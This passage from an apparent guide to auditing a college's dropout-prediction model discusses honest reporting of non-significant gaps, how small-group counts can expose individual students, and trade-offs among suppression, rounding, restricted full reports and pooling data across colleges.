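Reports that print only statistically significant results mislead readers. Such a report on this college would include the 2.5-point gap for women but omit the 10-point gap for special needs, and readers would assume the omitted gap was smaller. A lender with no disability data should write that it did not test for a disparity by disability, because writing that it "found no disparity by disability" could mislead readers in a similar way.

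### Publishing results for small groups

Detailed counts make an audit easier to check, but they can reveal individuals' outcomes. If a table shows that all four special-needs students on a nursing course dropped out, anyone who knows one of them learns that the student dropped out. A rate of 0% or 100% carries this risk even without a count.

The usual precaution is to withhold any count below a minimum, such as ten, but readers can often work out the missing number. In the specimen, withholding the count of 20 dropouts with special needs would not hide it if the college also published that 2,470 students in the cohort dropped out and that 2,450 of them had no special needs recorded, because readers could subtract one figure from the other. The college would have to withhold one of those figures too. Readers can also find a hidden count by comparing this year's report with last year's.

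Readers can also work out counts from precise statistics. The Greek thesis on the Portuguese data reported gaps to four decimal places, which was enough to work out that two of its eight students with special needs had dropped out. A reader with a calculator can also work out from a Wilson interval of 30% to 95% that the model found three out of four. Rounding the counts prevents this but can distort the rates. If the college rounded its counts to the nearest ten, 13 out of 20 would become 10 out of 20, and the published rate would fall from 65% to 50%.

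To protect the privacy of students in the smallest groups, a college can prepare two versions of the report. The full version, with every count, goes to people who have both a duty of confidentiality and the power to act, such as the disability office or an outside auditor. In the public version, the college states that it tested about 60 students with special needs, that this was too few to judge how well the model works for them, and that staff reviewed the cases the model missed.

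More data would help with both privacy and precision, but one college may never have enough. At 20 dropouts with special needs a year, this college would need more than seven years to reach the roughly 150 needed to detect a 10-point gap, and it would probably have replaced the model by then. Eight colleges of the same size could reach that number in one year by combining their counts, if they used the same vendor's model and defined special needs the same way.
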